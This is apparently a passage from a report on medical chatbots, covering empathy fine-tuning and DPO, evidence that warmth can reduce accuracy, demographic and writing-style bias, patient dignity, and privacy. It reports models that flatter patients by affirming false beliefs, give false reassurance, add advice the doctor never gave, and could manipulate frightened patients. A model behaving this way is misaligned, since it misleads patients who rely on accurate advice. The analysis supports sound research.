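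Fine-tuning changes an existing model by training it further on chosen examples. Tsai and Chen (2025), in *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems*, wanted examples of doctors comforting upset patients, but doctors on consultation websites usually answer briefly. They therefore had other LLMs rewrite about 110,000 real exchanges from one such site. In just over half, the LLM rewrote only the doctor's answer, to make it compassionate. In the rest, it rewrote the patient's question to express fear, anxiety, embarrassment, frustration or distrust, and the doctor's answer to soothe that feeling while keeping the medical information. Fine-tuning then makes the model more likely to produce each successive word of the rewritten answer.

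Preference training also shows the model what to avoid. In the older form, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot trains to score well on those predictions. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the second model. Each training example consists of a patient's message, a preferred reply and a rejected reply. Training tries to make a number called the loss as small as possible, and for one example the loss is

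L = −log σ( β log [P(y⁺ | x) ÷ P₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [P(y⁻ | x) ÷ P₀(y⁻ | x)] )

where

- x is the patient's message, y⁺ the preferred reply and y⁻ the rejected reply;
- P(y | x) is the probability that the model, at this point in training, would answer x with y;
- P₀(y | x) is the same probability for the model as it was before training;
- β is a positive number that sets how much a change in these probabilities counts;
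- σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, by the rule σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and log is the natural logarithm.

Suppose β is 0.5. Before training, P and P₀ are equal, so both ratios are 1 and both logarithms are 0. The loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5 ≈ 0.69. Now suppose that training has made the preferred reply twice as probable as before and the rejected reply half as probable. The logarithms are 0.69 and −0.69, so

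L = −log σ(0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.69) = −log σ(0.69) ≈ −log 0.67 ≈ 0.41

The loss has fallen, so training will keep changing the model in this direction. With a larger β, a smaller change would have lowered the loss by the same amount, and the model would have stayed closer to its starting point.

No term in the DPO formula depends on whether a reply is true. If the preferred replies are kinder but contain more mistakes, DPO makes both kindness and mistakes more likely.

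### What the preferred replies teach

Tsai and Chen used the soothing rewrites as preferred replies and the doctors' original answers as rejected ones, so DPO trained the model to move away from what the doctors had written. They tested the methods on a very small Llama model with one billion parameters. Another LLM scored how empathetic, comforting and reassuring its answers were. The average was 0.54 for the original model, 0.64 with a caring prompt and 0.67 after DPO, so the prompt alone produced most of the gain.

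Tsai and Chen tested whether the model had kept its medical knowledge by measuring how many words its answers shared with the doctors' answers. Overlap rose after training, which they took as a good sign. But a reply can share nearly every word with a doctor's answer and still give the wrong dose.

The example that opens their paper suggests that such a measure can miss additions to the doctor's answer. A patient asks why an eardrum that has healed still hurts, and the doctor briefly compares the healing to that of cut skin. The empathetic version says the worry is understandable, but it also adds three things the doctor had not suggested. It proposes to "take a closer look at your ears", which a chatbot cannot do, advises avoiding loud noises, and mentions further treatments.

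In *Empathy by Design*, Umucu, Solis and colleagues (2025) used DPO to build a system for people who care for relatives with dementia. They collected questions from carers' forums and medical sources, then had an LLM write a preferred and a rejected reply to each, using instructions that differed in several ways.

| | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Friendly and sympathetic | Rude and cold |
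| Terminology | Simple but accurate | Complex but accurate |
| Medicines and supplements | Do not prescribe | Prescribe |
| Length | 100 tokens (words or parts of words) | 200 tokens |

Umucu and colleagues report that DPO made their models both more accurate and more empathetic, and that these models outperformed commercial systems. This is encouraging, but the study's design cannot show that warmth and accuracy improve together. A model that has learned to write half as much and never prescribe has fewer chances to be wrong. The instructions also asked for accurate terminology in both replies in each training pair, so the pairs gave the model little direct practice in telling true statements from false ones.

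Their system prompt required the model to start every answer with one compassionate sentence. This guarantees some sympathy but always puts it at the start, which was also a weakness of the HELP-Med chatbots.

### An experiment on warmth

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, Nature, April 2026) is the most direct test of the trade-off between warmth and accuracy. The researchers took 1,617 ChatGPT conversations donated by users and told GPT-4o to rewrite each of the 3,667 replies to sound warmer while preserving the exact meaning. They checked a sample of 50 rewrites, then fine-tuned GPT-4o and four open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on the rewritten conversations.

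The researchers compared each warm model with its original on questions with verifiable answers, covering general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. They reworded the medical exam questions so that "a 15-year-old boy" became "my brother, a 15-year-old". The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm models' error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, and 8.6 points higher in medicine.

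The gap changed when the user's message contained more than the question. Some messages also stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." These messages test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy.

| What the message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
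| The question and deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions, so the range probably describes the worse combinations of model and message.

The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the paper (2026) gives a medical example. When asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, most models call it a hoax. A warm model might answer that it is "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief!" Someone who believed this could delay calling an ambulance.

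Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether something other than warmth had caused the errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their replies were shorter (734 characters against 877), and shorter replies contained slightly more errors, but adjusting for length still left a 7.0-point gap in errors between the warm models and the originals.

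In the most important check, the researchers fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, direct and without emotion. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which suggests that retraining on these conversations did not itself reduce accuracy. But a "direct, concise" style may improve accuracy and so hide some damage from retraining. The researchers also acknowledge that the warm and cold styles may differ in more than warmth.

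Warm system prompts also increased errors, though less consistently than fine-tuning. The researchers are more cautious in the published paper than in the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). They replaced "makes" with "can" and added that other ways of producing warmth may not have the same effect.

### Is warmth the cause?

Shi and colleagues argue that it mostly is not. In October 2026 they reported an experiment that, unlike Ibrahim's, included control models fine-tuned on the same conversations with the replies unchanged. They used a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and three small models, two of them newer than any in Ibrahim's experiment. The table gives the scores on medical exam questions.

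| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on the original replies | After fine-tuning on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 57% | 56% |
| Qwen3 8B | 66% | 63% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 68% | 58% | 59% |

The warm versions lost accuracy, but the versions trained on unaltered replies lost almost as much or slightly more. Shi and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to the difference between the long, varied training conversations and the single-question tests.

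This result is hard to reconcile with Ibrahim's cold models, which were trained on conversations from the same collection and kept their accuracy. One possible reason is that Shi's team used nearly ten times as many conversations, so any damage from the data would have been greater. Another is that Shi's models chose their answers to medical questions from a list, whereas Ibrahim's wrote theirs out in full. Ibrahim's warm models also did well on a test that let them choose from a list. A warm model may therefore be able to identify the right answer but still soften or abandon it when writing to a person. This would fit both experiments, but neither team tested it.

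Shi and colleagues also tried to train warmth and accuracy together. They built a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely, and made two versions of it. In one, every reply was warm. In the other, replies were direct for mathematics, firm for correcting false beliefs, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support.

The version with uniform warmth kept the models' medical exam scores within 2 points of their original level. This is good evidence that a model can learn a warm tone without losing medical knowledge, but the training examples came from the same families of questions as the tests, so results might be worse on unfamiliar questions. Varying the tone gave no advantage in medicine, where scores fell by 2 to 4 points.

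The varied tone did lead to better honesty scores than uniform warmth in all three models. The test checks whether a model contradicts what it earlier said it believed when a prompt pressures it. Uniform warmth lowered scores on this test by 9 to 23 points. But in the larger experiment, the warm versions scored higher for honesty than the versions trained on unaltered replies, so the effect of tone on honesty is still unclear.

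Shi's team found further support for their view when they added emotional remarks to the questions. The original Llama model's medical reasoning score fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes sent upset users to a crisis service without answering the medical question. The model trained on the smaller set lost only about 4 points. Training on emotional support may therefore help a model answer medical questions accurately when a patient is distressed.

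Other results from the same study support Ibrahim's side. In a single trial run, Shi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward one model mainly for empathy. It became more empathetic, but its factual recall and honesty got worse. None of their methods came close to eliminating sycophancy. The most successful fine-tuning raised the share of cases in which Llama resisted agreeing with the user from 3.7% to 9.6%. The best prompt did better, but Llama still agreed in 77% of cases.

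Both teams think developers can reduce the conflict by training for accuracy and tone together. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, like those a skilled therapist might provide. The models in both studies are much weaker than today's best chatbots, so the size of the effect in current products is unknown.

### Agreement in health advice

For the woman with the biopsy, sycophancy could be more dangerous than a gap in medical knowledge. Suppose she types that she is terrified but thinks "carcinoma" is the harmless kind of growth. Her message combines an emotion with a false belief, and Ibrahim's warm models did worst on messages like this. An honest and kind reply would be, "I wish I could tell you that. Carcinoma does mean cancer, but the word alone doesn't show how serious it is." A model that has learned to avoid contradicting people may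 not correct her, and she may then see no reason to ring the clinic in the morning.

Patients may also argue with a correct answer. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of research on how models write, describes a test of ten models in medical conversations where the user objected increasingly strongly. How well the models resisted the objections depended on the clinical task, and their ranking differed from that in an earlier test of sycophancy. A clinic therefore cannot rely on one general score when choosing a model.

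Outside medicine, some models now almost never affirm a false statement, even when users repeat it. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which users repeated the same false statement to seven models. The best model affirmed it in 0.08% of replies and the worst in 12.3%. Some models switched back and forth between accepting and rejecting the statement. A patient could keep asking until she got the answer she hoped for.

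A friendly manner also makes errors harder to notice. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports on experiments at Penn State University in which people put more trust in a more conversational chatbot, even when its information was badly wrong. Tools for checking the chatbot's statements made people more sceptical. If warmth both adds errors and increases trust, patients are more likely to act on the errors, so a small loss of accuracy matters more in a warm chatbot than in a cold one.

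### Editing a doctor's reply

A clinic can reduce the risk by leaving the medical content to a doctor and using the model only to adjust the tone. Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Generation to Collaboration*, using 163 messages that men had sent through a hospital's patient portal after surgery to remove the prostate. Several LLMs either wrote a new reply from the patient's message alone or edited the doctor's reply, which averaged 66 words, to make it more empathetic. LLM judges rated more than 90% of both the generated and the edited replies as more empathetic than the doctor's original.

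To check the facts, the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash split each reply into separate medical statements and compare them with the doctor's. They then calculated two shares:

recall = statements in the doctor's reply that the new reply kept ÷ all statements in the doctor's reply

precision = statements in the new reply that the doctor's reply supports ÷ all statements in the new reply

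Low recall means information is missing, and low precision means the model has added something. Gemini also wrote the replies in the next comparison. The stricter editing prompt added explicit limits on what the model could change.

| How Gemini produced the reply | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote it from the patient's message | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Edited the doctor's reply, simple prompt | 0.95 | 0.89 |
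| Edited the doctor's reply, stricter prompt | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that generated replies are warm but unreliable, while edited ones stay accurate. Their example is a man who asked when he could ride a bicycle again and got a kind but factually wrong generated reply. The scores do not prove that generated replies were false, because they measure how well a reply matches the doctor's. A model that has never seen the doctor's reply is unlikely to repeat its contents, and true information that the doctor left out counts against it. The researchers acknowledge that such replies "may be medically sound". The comparison also seems to cover only the 14 questions that a doctor could answer without the patient's record.

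The other 149 questions are a better argument for editing. Answering them depended on information such as test results and treatment history, which the doctor already knew but a model working from the message alone would have to guess or avoid.

Editing also introduced errors. Two urologists reviewed the 163 replies that Llama 3.1 had edited with the simple prompt and found possible inventions or inaccuracies in 32, about one in five. In 13, the model had recommended follow-up that the doctor had not. Eleven contained assumptions or factual errors, four gave false reassurance or caused needless fear, and four added irrelevant advice, such as trying a more cushioned seat. The stricter prompt was a response to problems like these.

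When asked for more empathy, Gemini kept what the doctor had written but added more material of its own, especially when the original was short. As the researchers changed the instruction from "empathic" to "high empathic" and then "extreme empathic", precision fell from 0.91 to 0.80 and then 0.78, while recall stayed about the same. These scores may be too high, since Gemini was checking its own edits.

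Editing sometimes made a reply less personal because the model removed a doctor's reference to an earlier conversation. A general phrase of sympathy does not replace evidence that the doctor remembers the patient.

These problems are a good reason for the doctor to read the edited version before sending it. In the study of intensive care explanations described earlier, the model wrote the first draft and a physician revised it, so the person responsible for the answer checked it last.

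### Length and reading difficulty

A caring reply doesn't have to be long. Ibrahim's warm models wrote less than the original models, and Umucu's preferred replies were half the length of the rejected ones. But when the models in Luo's study used the simple prompt to edit doctors' replies, the edited replies contained 28% to 53% more medical statements than the doctors' versions, giving an anxious patient more to read and interpret.

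Barone and colleagues used an "empathy prompt" to make GPT-5's answers easier to read, but the prompt did not mention feelings. In it, they told GPT-5 to use short sentences and common words and to aim for a better readability score. They had requested the original answers in "a formal, scientific tone, in the third person", which helps to explain why those were so hard to read. The improvement therefore shows that GPT-5 can write plainly when told to, but it is little evidence of how empathy affects reading difficulty.

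With a third prompt, GPT-5 rewrote physicians' answers in plain language with a supportive tone. These rewrites had a reading level of grade 10.3, close to the 10.0 from the empathy prompt. Adding a supportive tone to plain language evidently doesn't have to make a text much harder to read.

Plain language may make answers less accurate, though the evidence is thin. On real patients' questions from a consultation website, experts gave Claude's formal answers 5 out of 5 for accuracy and its plain-language answers 1.5. For several of the rewritten answers, the average was 3 with a standard deviation of 2.83. On a five-point scale, that is possible only with two scores, a 5 and a 1, so the panel seems to have been two people who sometimes disagreed completely. Both rated Claude's plain-language answers poorly, but the patients trusted them slightly more than the formal ones (4.75 out of 5 versus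 4.65).

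## Does every patient get the same respect?

A chatbot's answer can be warm and accurate and still treat the patient as if she matters less. It might scold her about her weight, suggest fewer tests because she is poor, or make a decision that should be hers. Many models change their advice in experiments that vary only who the patient is or how she writes, but the direction of the change differs between studies, and some tests have found no difference.

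### How care injures dignity

People use "dignity" for two things, which *Understanding the dignity experience of South African patients in primary palliative care* calls intrinsic and extrinsic dignity. Intrinsic dignity is the worth that everyone has by being human, and nobody can gain or lose it. Extrinsic dignity is a person's sense of being valued, which depends partly on how other people treat them. Serious illness often damages extrinsic dignity because patients lose independence and have to rely on strangers.

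*A taxonomy of dignity* (Jacobson, 2009) lists 24 kinds of injury to people's sense of worth, from rudeness to assault, and eight ways of supporting another person's dignity, such as paying attention and not judging. It is based on 64 interviews, nearly all in Toronto, with people marginalized by illness or poverty, people who provided services to them, and people working in health and human rights.

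Jacobson found that an act injures dignity only when someone interprets it as an injury, so a chatbot can humiliate a patient without feeling any contempt. Jacobson also found that injury is more likely when one party is sick, ashamed or confused and the other has more knowledge or power, which describes most conversations between a patient and a medical chatbot. People who have been humiliated before are also quicker to see an insult in a small slight, so the same sentence may hurt one patient and not another.

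Chochinov, a Canadian psychiatrist, wrote the best-known advice on avoiding such injuries. Chochinov (2007), in *Dignity and the essence of medicine*, arranges it under four letters:

- **A, attitude:** clinicians examine their assumptions about the patient and check whether they are true.
- **B, behaviour:** they show respect in small acts, such as asking permission before an examination and using words the patient understands.
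- **C, compassion:** they are aware of the patient's suffering and wish to relieve it.
- **D, dialogue:** they learn about the person who has the illness, for instance by asking "What should I know about you as a person".

Chochinov gives the example of treating someone's severe arthritis without knowing that the patient is a musician. For dialogue, Chochinov suggests phrases such as "This must be frightening for you", which is very close to "This must be awful", an example of unwelcome sympathy given by Sinclair's team. The difference is probably in what follows, since Chochinov wants the clinician to go on and ask what matters most to the patient.

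A chatbot can't adjust a pillow, but much of the rest also applies to text. For six of the injuries Jacobson describes, the table gives an invented example of how a chatbot might cause each one and an alternative in the spirit of Chochinov's advice.

| Injury | What a chatbot might do | A more respectful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Condescension | Explain what insulin is to someone who has just described adjusting her dose | Find out what she knows and start from there |
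| Dismissal | Put a woman's chest pain down to stress | Ask about the pain before suggesting a cause |
| Labelling | Call a patient "non-compliant" | Describe what happened: "You missed two doses" |
| Grouping | Assume that a gay man's question about a rash is about HIV | Answer the question, and ask about risks as for anyone else |
| Disregard | Discuss chemotherapy at length after the patient has said she doesn't want it | Acknowledge her wish and explain what it would mean |
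| Restriction | Present one treatment as the only choice | Set out the options and ask whether she wants a recommendation |

Clinicians may underreport violations of patients' dignity. In *Dignity Violations and Barriers to Dignity Assurance for Terminally Ill Patients*, health professionals reported behaviour such as humiliation, inattentiveness and manipulation relatively rarely, but they were describing their own profession. Research on chatbots has mostly measured whether the tone or advice changes with the patient, which is easier to measure than dignity.

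### Is the tone equally warm?

In *Can AI Relate*, Gabriel, Puri and colleagues (2024) tested this on GPT-4. They collected posts from 26 mental health forums on Reddit and had the model guess each writer's race, age and gender. A member of the team checked 100 posts and agreed with GPT-4 on race in 94% of them. GPT-4 then replied to 878 posts, and a program trained to recognise empathy scored the replies.

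Replies to writers GPT-4 judged to be Black scored 2% to 15% lower on empathy than replies to writers it judged to be white or whose race it could not guess. For presumed Asian writers, the gap was 5% to 17%. Gender and age made no significant difference. Replies from other Reddit users showed a similar bias, with empathy scores about 11% lower for presumed Black writers than for presumed white ones.

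But the posts also differed in topic, and only 47 came from presumed white writers. To remove the differences in topic, the researchers ran a second experiment with 11 posts that gave no clue to who the writer was. They added either a plain statement ("I am a 32yo Black woman") or a hint, such as a hairstyle. GPT-4's overall empathy score varied little across the groups, from 0.47 to 0.55, compared with 0.53 for the unaltered posts. Scores for replies from people recruited online varied more, from 0.34 to 0.54.

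The contrast is clearest for emotional warmth, which the program scored from 0 to 2. The published figures average 0.70 for people's replies to Black writers and 0.88 for their replies to white writers, compared with 1.34 and 1.36 for GPT-4. In this experiment, GPT-4's replies were warmer than people's and differed less by race. The larger gap in the first experiment may have come from the subjects of the posts, or GPT-4 may respond to dialect and other cues that one added sentence doesn't reproduce.

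Two clinical psychologists compared GPT-4's replies with those of other users. Both scored GPT-4 higher for emotional response, but one found it too direct. Gabriel and colleagues suggest that a model with no experiences to share tends to act as an adviser, and that some clinicians may see this as "talking down" to the patient.

A difference in tone isn't always unfair. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025) gave models from four families the same emotional experiences with users of different ages, genders and cultures, and found that the models' responses varied substantially. But the researchers had told the models to tailor each reply to the user, and they want empathy to be both equitable and suited to a person's background. A teenager and an 80-year-old widower might reasonably get differently worded replies. To show unfairness, researchers have to find that one group gets worse replies,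 ideally as judged by people from that group.

*The Pursuit of Empathy* (2025), a study of chatbots for people with post-traumatic stress, is mildly reassuring because it found no statistically significant differences between the empathy ratings given by white raters and those given by other raters. Raters who were not white gave the replies slightly higher marks (3.81 against 3.53 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example). However, the study could easily have missed differences between communities, because all the raters were native English speakers and the researchers had to combine everyone who was not white into a single group.

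### The same symptoms, a different patient

Unequal advice is more serious than unequal warmth. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a study in which a team led by Mahmud Omar gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency department cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's social background. Across more than 1.7 million recommendations, the models suggested advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients with high incomes, and more often advised no further testing for those with low incomes.

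According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a review that covers the same experiment, the models also directed Black, homeless and LGBTQIA+ patients more often towards urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. They recommended mental health assessment for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as for other patients. Neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines justified the differences.

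Extra care here would often be an insult, even if it looks generous. A lesbian who comes in with abdominal pain and leaves with a psychiatric referral has experienced what Jacobson calls grouping, and she may also have undiagnosed appendicitis. Such treatment adds to an existing problem. *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models* cites figures showing that 16% of LGBTQIA+ people report discrimination in health care and 18% avoid care because they fear mistreatment.

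A newer study found the opposite pattern, with models recommending mental health referral less often for several of the social groups tested. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, wrote 100 emergency cases of dizziness and gave them to 12 models, with either no social description of the patient or one of 33. Each model answered five yes-or-no questions about every version ten times, which produced 2.04 million responses.

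| Description added to the case | Change in recommendation (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Black transgender woman | −12.2, mental health referral | −14.0 to −10.3 |
| Black and homeless | −9.1, mental health referral | −11.0 to −7.3 |
| Homeless | −7.7, mental health referral | −9.5 to −5.9 |
| Low income | +4.0, brain scan | 2.1 to 5.8 |

The last row also reverses Omar's finding that poorer patients were offered less imaging. Perhaps the models are different, or perhaps dizziness raises different associations from the mixture of cases in the earlier experiment. The fall in referrals isn't obviously bad. The models may have been withholding psychological help, or they may have been less likely to dismiss these patients' dizziness as anxiety. Either way, a developer could not correct the bias with one fixed adjustment, because one that helped with abdominal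 pain might make things worse for dizziness.

Tessler and colleagues found that the differences were largest in ambiguous cases and shrank when the case contained clearer diagnostic information. A model seems to rely more on details about the person when it has little information about the illness. This is worrying for consumer chatbots, since the people in HELP-Med often left out important symptoms, and it gives developers another reason to make chatbots ask questions before giving advice.

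Not every system shows measurable bias. In the Mount Sinai test of ChatGPT Health described earlier, the patient's race and gender made no significant difference to the triage advice.

### How the patient writes

Patients can reveal a lot about themselves without stating their race or income, for example by misspelling words, writing in a second language or sounding frantic. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) examined whether such details change the medical advice that models give. Zewe's MIT news article on the study, *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, reports that typos, extra white space, missing gender markers and uncertain, dramatic or informal language could all distort the recommendations. Such details sometimes influence clinicians too, but *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that changes of gender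 and style altered models' treatment advice more than clinicians'.

A larger study, *Sense and Sensitivity*, followed in September 2026. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues built 6,232 scenarios from patients' questions and medical cases. They had GPT-4o swap or remove the patient's gender in the originals, and rewrote some in a "colorful" tone (more emotional or colloquial) or an uncertain one. Five models and ten physicians then decided whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed to see someone in person, and whether they needed a test or referral. The majority view of three physicians on the original version counted as the right answer.

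On the original cases, GPT-4o agreed with that answer 91.7% of the time and individual physicians 90.5%. This comparison somewhat favours the physicians, because their own votes decided the right answer. When the researchers made the tone more colourful, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points and that of Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, by 15.9. Swapping or removing the patient's gender generally reduced these two models' accuracy by less. MedGemma, Google's medical model, never lost more than 3.6 points, although it started with the lowest accuracy.

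The rewriting might have accidentally changed the medical facts, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only the cases where the physicians' majority view stayed the same after the rewrite.

| Change in accuracy after rewriting (percentage points) | Manage at home | See someone in person | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| GPT-4o | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
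| Llama 3.3 | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| MedGemma | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | −0.7 | −12.5 | −19.5 |

The researchers picked cases in which physicians did not waver, so the physicians' row is not evidence of their steadiness. The other rows show that the models changed their answers in cases where the physicians did not, though most of the changes by GPT-4o, Llama and MedGemma were modest. Gourabathina and colleagues also found that most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and that rewriting often made this worse. Some models also missed necessary care.

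All five models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may be more consistent. This is worth checking because patients who write emotionally or hesitantly include many of those who most need a clear answer. If the woman with the biopsy result typed "im freaking out, it says CARCINOMA", she should get the same medical advice as someone who calmly asked for the definition.

### Labels and blame

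Jacobson defines labelling as attaching a term that implies moral failure or low status. "Addict", "schizophrenic" and "morbidly obese" can all work this way, and many clinicians now prefer phrases such as "a person with an opioid addiction", which name the illness without making it the person's identity. Labels can also affect how patients see themselves. *Dignity in mental health care* describes how people's self-respect can depend on whether others respect them, and connects the loss of self-respect with self-stigma, in which patients come to believe what the label implies.

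Assumptions do harm even when the wording is polite. Chochinov asks whether a health worker who meets a confused homeless man will think he is drunk before considering a metabolic disorder, and whether a history of mental illness makes doctors suspect that a patient is faking. LLMs can pick up similar assumptions from their training text. *Same child, different risk*, a study of how models explain childhood obesity, cites earlier research in which four major commercial models repeated debunked medical claims about race.

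A chatbot's advice about weight can hurt someone even if it contains no offensive words. Gabriel's team recall that Tessa, a chatbot for people with eating disorders, advised patients with anorexia to diet and monitor their weight. A filter for stigmatising terms would not have blocked this advice, which might be harmless to another patient.

Avoiding judgement can also go too far. In *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed focus groups an LLM's answer to a question about long-term opioid use for chronic pain. The answer emphasised better physical function and quality of life and played down the risks. A public health professional said she had hardly ever seen such a positive account of the subject, but none of the participants who had lived with opioid addiction raised a concern. Respect for these patients includes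 telling them about the danger, as the General Medical Council's rule on kindness would require.

Gabriel's team tried to reduce the racial gap in empathy by adding instructions to the prompt, with inconsistent results. Telling GPT-4 to ignore the writer's race, age and gender left a significant gap, but telling it to take them into account removed the gap. Neither instruction was enough for GPT-3.5. The instruction to ignore these details worked for Mental-LLaMA, a smaller model with extra training on mental health data. A clinic would therefore have to test any such prompt on the model it uses, and again after each update. An instruction to avoid particular words is probably easier for a model to follow, but the model could still express suspicion or suggest an unsuitable diet plan without using those words.

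### Who decides how much to say?

Respecting a patient's autonomy starts with finding out what she wants to know and how much of the decision she wants to make. The chatbots in HELP-Med left people free to choose but seldom asked what they thought or wanted. Some clinicians make a habit of asking. A vaccine specialist in one of Zhou's focus groups said that when people bring her misinformation, she acknowledges their worry, then asks permission to share other evidence. Timing matters too. A social worker recalled an abused woman who was offered help calling a service but wasn't ready, and who said that "the phone just felt so heavy". A chatbot that repeats a helpline number in every message could fail to recognise that someone isn't ready to call.

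In *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, Zohny, Allen and colleagues (2025) propose letting patients choose the style of conversation. They took four styles from a 1992 paper by Ezekiel and Linda Emanuel and had GPT-4 write a conversation in each style between a doctor and a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer.

- The paternalistic doctor judges what is best for the patient. GPT-4's version recommended removing the breast and warned her not to delay.
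- The informative doctor supplies facts and leaves the choice to her. This version went through the treatments with their risks and benefits.
- The interpretive doctor helps her work out what she values. This one asked what was most important in her life, learned about her job and her children, and looked for a plan that would avoid chemotherapy.
- The deliberative doctor discusses which values are worth pursuing and may try to persuade her. This one ended by scheduling an operation to remove only the tumour.

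The woman had the same tumour every time, but the paternalistic and deliberative conversations ended with different operations. GPT-4 also invented the patient's answers, so style alone may not explain the difference. Still, the result suggests that the choice of style can affect treatment as well as tone, and patients ought to know that before they choose.

The proposal is attractive because people differ in how much guidance they want, and the same person may want more on a bad day. A doctor may lack the time or skill to switch styles, but a chatbot can do so at once. Zohny and colleagues add that a system that offers no choice of style may impose one without anybody noticing. Their example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by how far they extended life and so did not account for patients who would prefer a shorter life of better quality.

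But they also worry that a patient might choose the style that protects her existing beliefs. Someone who wants only facts may hold a false assumption that a human doctor would notice and challenge, and someone who likes firm direction may never practise deciding for herself. Patients meet a variety of styles among human doctors by luck, which offers some protection, though the researchers doubt that leaving this to luck is fair.

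The other danger is manipulation. Zohny's team cite an experiment in which GPT-4 was much better than human debaters at changing people's minds, especially when it had personal information about them. A deliberative chatbot would be instructed to persuade, and it would have a frightened patient's medical history. It could give her good reasons, or select the studies that favour one treatment and play on her fears, and she might not notice the difference. The team suggest clear warnings, a discussion of the chatbot's advice with a clinician, and a second LLM to check whether persuasion has become manipulation. The second model might have the same blind spots as the first, so the clinician seems the more dependable safeguard. Nobody had tried the four styles on real patients when Zohny's team wrote.

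### Answers that feel impersonal

A chatbot can treat all patients equally and still make them feel like case numbers. Zhou and colleagues heard this complaint in focus groups with ten public health professionals and ten members of the public. The groups discussed vaccines, opioid addiction or violence by a partner, and the members of the public who discussed addiction or violence had experienced it themselves. Participants described LLM answers as "analytical", "robotic" and "not personable". One woman with experience of opioid addiction said the list format added to the impression that no human was there.

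Lists help people find information, so the objection is partly about where chatbots use them. Bullet points are convenient for explaining how to prepare for a blood test, but using them to reply to someone describing abuse suggests that the chatbot just matched her message to a category. Participants also noticed that a list looks complete and seems to rank its items by importance, which can give false confidence.

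The content could be impersonal too. When asked whether a toxic partner can be nice for a long time, one LLM replied that toxic relationships can change if both partners are equally committed. Several participants reacted strongly, because the person asking might be in danger and the LLM had given her ordinary relationship advice. A survivor found the tone of such answers "a little too happy". One researcher wanted the answer to state plainly that what was happening was not acceptable. She also worried that professionals who spend their days reading text like this might start to write to patients in the same way.

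These groups cannot show how common the problem is, because they included only 20 people, who had seen recorded answers from a small OpenAI model and Google's search summaries and were asked to think of bad consequences. Members of the public were generally more positive about LLMs than the professionals. They valued having somewhere to turn without insurance, or when talking to another person felt like too much.

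Other participants pointed out that chatbots work best for people who already write well. A man who had lived with opioid addiction said users have to be "incredibly, anatomically specific" to get a useful answer, and a social worker doubted that her clients would phrase their questions that way. A public health director had tried to use an LLM to adapt health information for Spanish speakers who read at the level of a nine- or ten-year-old, but could not get a usable version.

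## Who can see what a patient tells a chatbot?

The woman with the biopsy result wrote one message about her diagnosis, her fear, what she hasn't told her sister, and her difficulty taking time off work. Suppose she sends it to the chatbot on her hospital's patient portal, and then to ChatGPT. The replies might be nearly identical, and the same company might have built both models. In the United States, her legal protection would still be very different, because coverage under the main federal health privacy law depends on who holds the information, however sensitive it is.

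### The hospital's copy

That law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), binds most care providers, health insurers, and the contractors that handle patient information for them. A hospital that uses an outside company's chatbot therefore has to sign a contract, called a business associate agreement, that limits what the company can do with patients' messages. OpenAI sells a version of its chatbot for this purpose, ChatGPT for Healthcare, and by default does not train its models on what people type there.

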